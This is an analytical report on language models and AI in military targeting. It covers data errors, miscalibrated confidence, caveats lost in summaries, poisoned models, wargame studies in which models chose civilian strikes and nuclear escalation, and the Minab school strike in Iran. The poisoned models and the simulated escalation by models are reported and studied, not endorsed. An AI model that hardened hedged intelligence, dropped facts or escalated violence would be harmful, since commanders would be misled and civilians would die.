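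Stale data causes a different problem, because the software may work perfectly and still give a wrong answer. If a building became a clinic last week, software that correctly reads last month's report will identify it as a warehouse. Fixing that error takes a newer report, whereas a program that was not trained on pictures of deserts needs more varied training pictures. Calling both problems "bad data" makes it easy to choose the wrong remedy.

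Data can also be lopsided. One sensor may send so many reports from a single valley that the software and its users give that valley too much weight, while another area may look quiet only because nobody is watching it. Data on a force's own units can be uneven too, because some units have poor communications and report their positions late or not at all. A missing report in an office usually leads to a reminder email, but a missing position report in a strike plan may mean that vehicles marked as enemy on the map belong to a friendly unit.

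### Unreliable confidence scores

A confidence score is very useful to a reviewer if the program is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the objects it scores at 0.9, for example, are what the label says. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the scores from image classifiers "often dubious" because a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong label. In the invented example above, the image-recognition software scored one truck at 0.91, but that score alone does not mean the label has a 91% chance of being right.

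Language models can state their confidence when asked, with mixed results. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six developers on question answering and examined 167 wrong answers that came with a confidence figure. For 120 of them (72%), the model put its confidence at about 80 or more out of 100. A provisional rescoring counted fewer answers as wrong and lowered the share to about half. Under either scoring, a headquarters that gave extra checks only to answers below 80 would have let a large share of the errors through.

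*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found slightly more encouraging results. It compared 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome. Two models did better than the human tester. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a buyer who chooses a model for its accuracy may get less reliable confidence scores. The questions were also multiple-choice, with fixed answers, unlike most questions about a building behind enemy lines.

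A score can be wrong as a probability and still be useful for sorting. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, then gave a probability for each. The probabilities were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems it went on to solve. If the same holds for targeting, a headquarters could use the scores to decide which files to check first, but not to exempt any file from checking.

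Models may also give less information about uncertainty when the stakes are high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, who found that language models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. The study did not test models in a military setting, but severe scenarios and anxious users are common in a targeting cell.

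Even perfect calibration would leave some uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues compare it to a fair coin. Someone who has watched thousands of tosses can know that heads comes up half the time, but still cannot predict the next one. Similarly, more data about families in general cannot remove all the uncertainty about whether a particular family will return home before tonight's strike.

### Lost caveats

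Intelligence reports depend on words such as "possibly" and "appears", and language models often change them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite single sentences without changing their meaning. Another model then judged whether each new sentence sounded more or less certain than the original, and the researchers compared its judgements with those of 129 people. In one radiology report, a feature on a scan was possibly due to lung disease, but the rewrite stated this as fact.

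The models changed certainty most often when they turned scientific findings into news, in up to 75% of the sentences. They changed it in 12.5% to 38% of sentences taken from radiology reports, where four of the five models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The radiology figures are probably the better guide to intelligence work, because both kinds of report describe a particular case that the model has no other information about. When the models rewrote whole radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the sentences, although the researchers had not validated that measurement as thoroughly.

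A small error rate matters more when people summarise summaries, as military staffs do. An analyst condenses a report, a shift leader condenses the analyst's work, and a briefing officer turns the result into one slide. By the time the slide reaches the commander, "the caller may have meant this building" can become "a caller confirmed rockets at this building". Belem and colleagues imitated this process by having models repeatedly paraphrase their own output. A small Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. Telling models to preserve certainty helped, but in tests on scientific text about 40% of the rewrites still changed it.

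### Deliberate deception

Enemy soldiers have a stronger reason to defeat a targeting system than hackers or the occasional dishonest contractor have to defeat an office system, because the soldiers may be killed if it works. They hide their most valuable equipment, which is often already rare, so the software has few examples to learn from. Probasco and colleagues argue that in such cases AI is less useful than traditional intelligence analysis, because human analysts can draw on a richer understanding of the situation.

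Deception also makes the error rate in the formula unreliable. Suppose a program mislabels 1% of buildings in a test. If an enemy works out that the program associates trucks at night with rocket stores, it can park trucks outside an empty school and move the rockets by day in ambulances. The 1% no longer applies, because nobody had arranged the test buildings to fool the program. The enemy can also see which decoys attract bombs and build more of them, so it may get better feedback than the attacker does.

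Somebody could also tamper with the data or the model. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco include poisoned sensor data among the causes of failure. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports Michael's concern that a rogue developer could "poison the model". Michael was in a dispute with a supplier at the time, which gave him a reason to stress the danger, but it would exist with any supplier. A poisoned model that behaved normally on office work could pass many checks before anyone gave it a target list.

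### Training models on classified data

Models trained on classified military data might make fewer of these errors. The Pentagon was discussing such training in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Until then, models could use classified documents to answer questions but could not be trained on them. The training would take place in approved data centres, on copies of commercial models, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. It planned to start with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

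When a model only reads documents, the software around it can check each user's clearance before fetching anything. Training on those documents adjusts the model's internal numbers, which leaves no separate document to lock away. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, pointed out that if the whole department shared one model, people could get information they lacked the clearance to see. The secrets would probably not reach the public, because only the military would use these versions. An internal leak of this kind might reveal salaries in an ordinary company, but in a targeting cell it might reveal an informant's name.

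*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) explains why filters do not solve the problem. A model can reveal a secret by paraphrasing it, and a filter cannot tell which training documents an answer came from. The paper proposes a strict rule that a person may use a model only if that person may read every document used to train it. The researchers work at Microsoft and built the rule into one of its products, so they have a commercial interest in it. The logic is still sound, because under this rule no answer can reveal a training document to someone without permission to read it.

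The rule would burden an intelligence service. Only the few people cleared for all of a headquarters' secrets could use a model trained on all of them, and a model for the whole headquarters would have to be trained only on material that everyone there may read. Commanders would have to choose between training a model on more material and letting more people use it, or pay for several models.

How much a trained model leaks depends on the data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes repetition as one of the strongest factors, because models reproduce text much more often if it appears many times in their training data. This raises the risk for intelligence files, since staff copy an important report into dozens of other documents. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), extra training increased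 the leakage of personal details from a set of artificial records but reduced the total from a set of pathology records, even though more names leaked. The Pentagon would need to measure leakage on its own data, including written secrets, which its tests on satellite pictures will not cover.

Training also makes stale information harder to remove. If an analyst corrects a document, a model that reads the document gets the correction at once, but a model trained on the old version may keep repeating it until engineers retrain it. Training is therefore better suited to facts that change slowly, such as what a type of missile launcher looks like, than to who is using a building.

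### How an office error reaches a strike plan

In Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's example of the four long-range missiles, when the pilots' qualification records have a gap, the planner has to phone the squadron. That is slow, but the planner at least knows that something is missing.

A wrong record is more dangerous than a missing one. Suppose a squadron clerk uses a chatbot to turn a training log into a table, and the table lists a pilot as qualified although the qualification ran out in March. For months the only effect is an inaccurate training report. Then the headquarters connects the squadron's records to its scheduling algorithm, which assigns the pilot to the mission without breaking any of its rules. If the squadron notices in time, the planners have to find another crew. If not, a pilot without a current qualification takes off with the missiles. The error is the same, but L has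 risen, and the last person to check the table checked it only for use as a training report.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list other last-minute questions from their own experience. A planner may need to know whether an aircraft is certified for a weapon, or which missiles a ship can still fire after half its launch cells have failed. Units can be reluctant to share the records that hold the answers because they worry that outsiders will misread the data or find mistakes. The two authors call these concerns reasonable but want the units to help design any connection to their records instead of refusing it.

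Sharing records is probably right, since people also make mistakes on the phone and a shared record gives more people a chance to spot an error. But before a unit connects its records, it should check them again to the standard a strike requires.

### Comparison with the existing process

Supporters of these systems can fairly reply that the existing process also produces mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that leaders must weigh the new risks against those of current practice. The past mistakes they name include NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Both happened before the Pentagon set up Maven, and large staffs and rigorous procedures did not prevent them.

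A military force could use software to remove some of the old causes of error, such as outdated no-strike lists and retyped coordinates, without letting a model judge which buildings matter.

Belgrade and Kunduz show that people make terrible mistakes without AI, but two disasters do not give an error rate. To judge whether people make fewer mistakes with AI, we would need to know how many targets were handled with and without it, and how many were wrong in each case. The performance claims for Maven concern speed and staff numbers rather than error rates.

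Even with good figures, people could disagree about what to compare. The invented upgrade above halves the error rate per output but doubles the total harm. A supporter can correctly cite the first result and a critic the second. They disagree about the effect of the extra strikes. If those strikes replace artillery barrages that would have killed more civilians, the total harm of the war may fall. If nobody previously had the staff to plan them, all the harm they do is additional.

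Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also concede that armed forces understand the flaws of the existing process fairly well, while the flaws of the new systems are "not yet well understood". This matters even if the two processes have the same error rate, because reviewers are better at catching mistakes they have seen before. An experienced officer already distrusts an old spreadsheet, but will find it much harder to know when to distrust a fluent paragraph with the right building and date and one missing fact.

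## How have language models performed in planning and strike simulations?

Researchers can study some of these flaws safely in simulations. In some studies, a language model plays a government in an invented crisis and chooses the government's actions. In others, a model writes part of a plan, which is graded by experts or by other models using experts' checklists. The American armed forces have also run exercises in which officers plan with AI or compete against it.

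### Strikes on civilian and dual-use targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested which targets language models choose in a simulated air war. One model plays all six fictional countries. On each of 14 turns, every country can take three actions from a menu of 30, and the next turn starts with a summary of what happened. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. He set ten of each model's simulations in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, and changed nothing else about the scenario.

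Half of the actions on the menu are strikes. Five are on military targets, five are on civilian targets (an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city), and five are on dual-use objects, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The first two measures are the average numbers of civilian and dual-use strikes per simulation. Drinkall treats any strike on a civilian target as crossing a "red line" because it appears to break the principle of distinction. Dual-use strikes fall in a "grey zone" because they may be lawful if the attacker weighs the civilian harm properly.

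A third measure, the harm score, covers severity. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected civilian casualties, the average from three real attacks in the past decade. These numbers range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The harm score is their average over the strikes a model chose, so it rises if the model switches from bridges to railway stations, even if it strikes no more often.

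| Measure | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Two-thirds | About one-third | One-sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Harm score, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Harm score, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Only some of these differences are statistically reliable. LLaMA-3.1 chose more civilian strikes than Gemini-2.5, and it was more likely than either Gemini-2.5 or GPT-4o to choose at least one. The data show no reliable difference between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5, and all three models chose dual-use strikes at similar rates. Region mattered less than the model. It had no clear effect on civilian strikes, but Gemini-2.5 chose 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. With only ten runs for each model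 in each region, the study could easily have missed smaller regional differences.

Each simulation contained 252 choices if every country used all its turns fully. On that assumption, civilian strikes made up about 1.4% of LLaMA-3.1's choices, but two-thirds of its simulated wars included at least one.

Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military planning means choosing a level of legal and moral risk, and that the rising harm scores are a warning about using models over many rounds of planning. The first conclusion is well supported for these three models. The second is less certain because, as Drinkall acknowledges, a menu in which half the actions are strikes may itself push a war towards more violence. The menu also states what each target is, so the simulation tests whether a model will attack a place described to it as a hospital, not whether it would miss a clinic in a building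 marked "warehouse".

### Attempts to reduce escalation

Drinkall adapted the simulation from one that Rivera and colleagues built to measure escalation and published in 2024. The original had eight countries and 27 possible actions over 14 simulated days. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and ran each simulation ten times. They scored actions from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The models tended to escalate suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback.

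Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replied that users without technical training could control much of this behaviour. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario, in which no invasion or cyberattack has yet happened. They used Mistral-7B, a small model they expected to escalate readily because its developers had given it little safety training, and ran the simulation ten times for each change.

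The first change was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks the next piece of text. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38%, from 6.37 to 3.96, and lowering it to 0.01 cut the score by 48%.

The second change was to the instructions. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%. Telling the model to write how it would balance its aims against the risk of provoking an opponent lowered it by 28%, and telling it to write about ways to de-escalate lowered it by 57%. With this last instruction, nuclear actions across the ten runs fell from about six to none. But every version still led to some escalation, and the best ones lowered the score on the final day by only about 40%.

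Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their results support the narrower claim that one small model does roughly what its instructions suggest. It would presumably also act more boldly if a user asked it to. As they admit, their score ignores whether a country achieves its aims, so a government that gave in to every demand could score very well. Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more repeatable but not necessarily correct.

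### Nuclear crises with newer models

Payne's experiment set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games over 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and said what they intended to do, though they did not have to follow through. They then acted at the same time, choosing from options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

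Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game's simulated accidents made an already extreme choice worse. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

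Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

GPT-5.2 looked much more restrained in another test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a country by picking one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23%, depending on the model.

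Part of the gap between the two studies arises because a game gives a model repeated chances to use nuclear weapons. A 2% chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about a third of 20-turn games. Payne's deadline games averaged only 11 turns, which would give about 20%, but GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all of its deadline games. The test format must therefore matter a great deal. Payne's models faced an opponent that might attack at any moment, and every game had a winner, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation.

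Jensen and colleagues' most useful result for planning staffs is that models often answered the same prompt differently. All five of a model's answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The study used a temperature of 1 and shuffled the options each time, which probably increased the variation. Shrivastava and colleagues had earlier found that rewording a prompt or just running it again changed models' decisions in military crisis simulations.

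Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios but also chose nuclear use most often, so a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but this caution did not carry over to arms control, where it refused to cooperate more often than five of the other seven models.

The choice of country affected the answers more than the framing did. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points.

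### Legal limits and contradictory intelligence

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The models had to propose a course of action in each scenario. Three language models then graded the answers using checklists that military law experts had written from the laws of war.

Claude Opus 4.6 respected the legal limits 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Three small models that can run on a laptop, which armed forces might want for troops without a reliable network connection, did so 31% to 38.5% of the time. Compressing the small models to save memory lowered their scores further, in one case from 31% to 7.5%. The larger commercial models mostly made subtle mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning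 their legal protection.

The gap between large and small models is too big for grading errors to explain, but the gaps among the top three are less certain. All three graders were also among the models tested. When Li and colleagues checked five models as graders on 27 scenarios, the models agreed with human experts 89% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues then removed 40% of the sentences describing the situation, and Claude's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74 out of 1. When they instead replaced 40% of the details with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, the score fell to 0.48. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the contradiction. In the invented example of the building with the clinic, a model that did this might accept the "warehouse" map entry and ignore the council notice that contradicts it. When details about terrain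 and civilians were missing, models often just compared the troop numbers that remained.

Letting models reason at length before answering helped a little. Across the five models with a reasoning mode, legal compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points and decision quality by 0.02. Li and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which the user tells the model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. That seems worth trying, but they did not test it.

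A higher refusal rate did not necessarily mean better legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios, while Claude refused 8.1% and complied with the law more often. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union. Versions built for the military may refuse less, but military staff who depend on a model need to know in advance which conflicts it will not help with.

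### Omissions in mission analysis

Before a staff compares courses of action, it defines the problem through mission analysis, which covers the tasks, the limits on the force, the known facts, the assumptions and what the commander still needs to find out. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on this step, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which builds planning tools for the US military.

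Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents. They also wrote 1,257 requirements for a good analysis. Each model wrote at least three briefs of up to 3,000 words per crisis, and another model graded them against the requirements. Four qualified planners checked a sample of the grading. The planners often disagreed with each other, and the grading model disagreed with them about as much.

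The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the requirements right. Briefs from the main group of 16 models included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that needed several documents, and 33% of those that the model had to infer. Models handled limits on the force fairly well (72%) but did badly at identifying the information a commander would need before deciding (31%).

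About 60% of the failures were outright omissions, and under 2% were clearly incorrect or unsupported statements. In one case, a table in the documents named seven partner governments, but the brief, which cited the table three times, wrote only "willing regional partners". The phrase wasn't false, but it was too vague for a planner to use to arrange permission to land aircraft in any of those countries.

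Each brief also contained about four mistakes from a list the experts had written in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. In the section on known facts, models made such mistakes in 44% of the cases where they could have. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably help. Removing the word limit raised scores, so some points had been missing because the models ran out of space.

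These results suggest that reviewers should look mainly for what a brief has left out. They cannot show that models do worse than officers, because no officers wrote briefs for comparison. A human planning team needs a week or more for each brief.

### Planning exercises with officers

A small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had a language model tool for four of the five planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year. *Human-Machine Planning*, by a faculty member and a graduate of the college (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), uses surveys and the supplier's usage records to describe what happened.

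Students used the tool most during mission analysis and less as planning went on. The few who kept using it reported getting better answers later, perhaps because they had learned how to question it or because only those who found it useful had continued. Many of the others were keen at first but became frustrated when they could not get anything useful from it.

Students used the tool most for subjects they knew least about. An army artillery officer said he was much more eager to use it when his role in the exercise was supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, more students worked in their own fields. They often found that the tool's answers repeated what they already knew, and they tended to ask each other instead.

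This pattern makes sense, since a beginner gains more from a general answer than an expert does. It also means that students relied on the model where they were least able to notice omissions, and during the step in which MA-Bench later found many omissions. For example, a gunner reading a supply plan may not know that it should mention fuel for the generators.

Chapa and Cantu recommend that planning teams compare their own analysis with the model's at set points in every phase. Officers who finish their own analysis first can check the model's against it. Chapa and Cantu give no figures for speed or plan quality, so the exercises show how officers used the tool but not whether it improved their planning.

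### The Air Force's human and machine trials

The US Air Force has published such figures from a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The table's results for the second experiment come from The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* and an Air Force account on Air University's website. The results for the third come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

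| Measure | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Courses of action | 10 from software, 3 from people | No comparison published |
| Usable share, software | 70% for one tool, before a correction | 97% for the best tool |
| Usable share, people | Accuracy "on par" with the software | 48% |

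The Air Force describes the software behind these results as algorithms and AI systems, so some of it may not have used a language model. In DASH-2, teams matched weapons to targets. DASH-3 covered wider problems, such as finding a route for a bomber, along with the refuelling aircraft and electronic support it would need. Conventional scheduling software, like that proposed for the air tasking cycle, suits this kind of problem.

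Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software in DASH-2 was about 400 times faster than people. The software produced ten options in eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. The total times differ by a factor of only 120, but the reported figure makes sense as a comparison of time per option, which was 0.8 seconds for the software and 320 seconds for people.

Not all of the plans would have worked. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. Checking could take up much of the time saved. According to Air University, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 for each problem. If 70% of them were usable, each tool would have produced about 1,800 unusable ones. Air University also says that one change to an algorithm would have raised the usable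 share from 70% to more than 90%, which suggests that many of the unusable solutions shared a single cause.

The DASH-3 figures favour the software by a wide margin, but they compare the best of several tools with people in general. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) noted that Air Force training does not typically cover such a scenario, which may help explain why fewer than half of the human plans were usable. A crew that had practised the problem for a month might have done much better.

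Henley, who works in public affairs for an Air Force wing, does not say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. The organisers saw no hallucinations. One officer described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point. The simulation could not fully include the weather, so staff announced closed airfields and delays themselves.

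A plan that works in a simulation may still fail in a war. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few models of military operations have been adequately validated, except those based on physics. A simulator can calculate whether a bomber has enough fuel to return, but it is much less reliable at predicting whether the enemy will move its air defences in the meantime.

### Which findings survive the objections

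Models in these tests choose from numbered menus, unlike decision-makers in a real war, and the menus clearly affect the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of the others, often to combine options or attach conditions to them. The exact rates of civilian strikes and nuclear threats are therefore weak evidence of what a model would recommend in a real war.

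Comparisons within a test are more reliable, because every model chooses from the same options. An unrealistic scenario does not excuse a model that changes its recommendation when asked the identical question again. A staff that asks once and gets a confident answer cannot know whether the model would repeat it a minute later. Asking several times would reveal the variation, though it would not show which answer was right.

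Rankings of models are the results least likely to last. Drinkall's three models were already old when the Pentagon moved its classified work from Claude to other companies' models in 2026. Rankings can also change with the subject, as Claude's answers on crises and arms control show. Still, every comparison from 2024 to 2026 found that models differ.

The findings about omissions and contradictory intelligence are also fairly reliable. All nine models in *WARBENCH* did much worse with contradictory reports. Omissions were the most common failure across all the models in MA-Bench, including some of the newest available. Better models may reduce both problems, but as of October 2026 they had not eliminated them.

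In most of the simulations the model acted alone, whereas a planning staff can reject its advice. This makes the nuclear results less alarming for ordinary planning, because a recommendation to use nuclear weapons is hard to overlook and any competent officer would question it. Staff review offers much less protection against a fact the model has left out or a contradiction it has obscured. None of the escalation studies tested what a human staff would do with the model's advice.

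Few of these studies compare models with people. Lamparth and colleagues found experts less aggressive than models in one crisis, and the Air Force found people slower and, in DASH-3, more often wrong. The difference in speed is too large to be explained by flaws in the method. The difference in quality is much less certain, because it depends on the best tool's results on an unfamiliar problem, assessed by judges whose methods the Air Force has not described.

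## What does AI-assisted targeting in recent wars show?

Recent wars involve real buildings, enemies who hide and commanders who are short of time, all of which simulations lack. But the attacking force usually holds the records of what its software recommended and keeps most of them secret. Outsiders have to rely on official statements, leaks and whatever investigators can find afterwards.

### The pace of strikes on Iran

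The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. By 11 March, Central Command counted 5,500 targets hit, and an Israeli official counted 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

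The best-known estimate of the pace comes from Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at a Washington think tank. He told CBS News that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them. Central Command's total averages about 460 a day over the first 12 days, so his estimate is a little high as an average but may fit the busiest days.

Reporters have also used the figure of 1,000 in other ways. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks on the first day, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets. These counts can differ because forces may not strike every target that software suggests, and may strike others that people chose years earlier.

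A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't measure how long it took to choose each target. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said the two countries had spent thousands of hours identifying sites before the war. Someone familiar with the American planning said staff had added hundreds of locations in the final weeks, which left much less time to review them.

### What Maven and Claude did in Iran

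Officials have confirmed that they used AI but have given few details. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools sifted data in seconds and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

Most of the more specific claims come from unnamed people. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates.

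An official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* says specialists enter buildings in a database as possible targets, sometimes years before a war. Planners then use Maven, with tools such as Claude, to draw up lists from the database and reorder them by distance or by the chance of destroying the target. If the first day's list was made this way, the software mostly chose among places that people had already labelled as military, and it could have ranked them perfectly without revealing that a label was false.

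The reported benefit is speed. Two people familiar with the tools told the Post that Maven and Claude had turned weeks of planning into real-time work and reduced Iran's ability to strike back. Fewer Iranian missiles would mean fewer deaths where they were aimed, but neither person gave a figure, and bombing without AI would also have destroyed launchers.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, while parents were collecting their children. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Reports citing Iranian state media give death tolls from 168 to 182.

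The building had once been part of an Iranian naval base. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015. It had its own entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But nobody had linked that tool to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises.

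The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late. Outdated target data was also a problem before military AI. In the mid-2010s, before the Pentagon set up Maven, some American target data in Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

The imagery behind the Minab strike was seven years old, according to the New York Times. Its age cannot be the whole explanation, because a picture taken in 2019 should already have shown the walls, the entrances and the play area. Someone still had to examine the picture closely, or compare it with an earlier one, and recognize that a playground was out of place at a naval building.

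The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts telling users to recheck old intelligence. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. American procedure also includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, but public reports do not establish whether Central Command used it. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

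It remains unclear what the Americans thought they were hitting. One person told the Post that the target list described the building as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. UN investigators say the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. A wrong label in the database would suggest that updates had been neglected for years, whereas a false report about a commander could be a recent mistake.

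A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data. The New York Times (2026) noted that staff sometimes do not verify information in the opening days of a war. A fuller Pentagon inquiry produced a first version of its report in April, which Central Command kept. By mid-October the Pentagon had not released it, and officials planned to wait until after the November elections at the earliest. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed.

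In September, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile aimed at the neighbouring base that missed. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission judged that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence, because the Americans knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. The US government rejects the report, which is not legally binding.

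Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that their own side was responsible for this error, which is unusually fast. But knowing about a mistake does not help unless the people choosing the next targets hear about it. Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, while American forces were still striking Iran, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had told investigators. By early July, it had also not ordered the usual in-depth review of the imagery and other intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

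### Whether AI contributed to the school strike

In March, Albergotti reported that people, not AI, were to blame. His sources said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. The site was a fixed target that had probably been on American lists for years, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. No public account shows that software invented the target or mislabeled the building. CBS News could not verify that the military used Claude in the strike.

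In Bloomberg's later account of the Pentagon inquiry, officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Hindustan Times, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

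People created the false label, and others may have skipped a check because they believed the software had done it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn of this risk. Software can contribute to a disaster in this way even when it works as its maker intended.

CNN's report about the alerts complicates this explanation, because commanders who saw a warning and overrode it were not misled by software that failed to warn them. One guess is that commanders bypassed the alerts in one program, and staff who later worked in Maven saw no alerts and assumed the data was current. Records of what appeared on each screen would settle the question, but the Pentagon has not released them.

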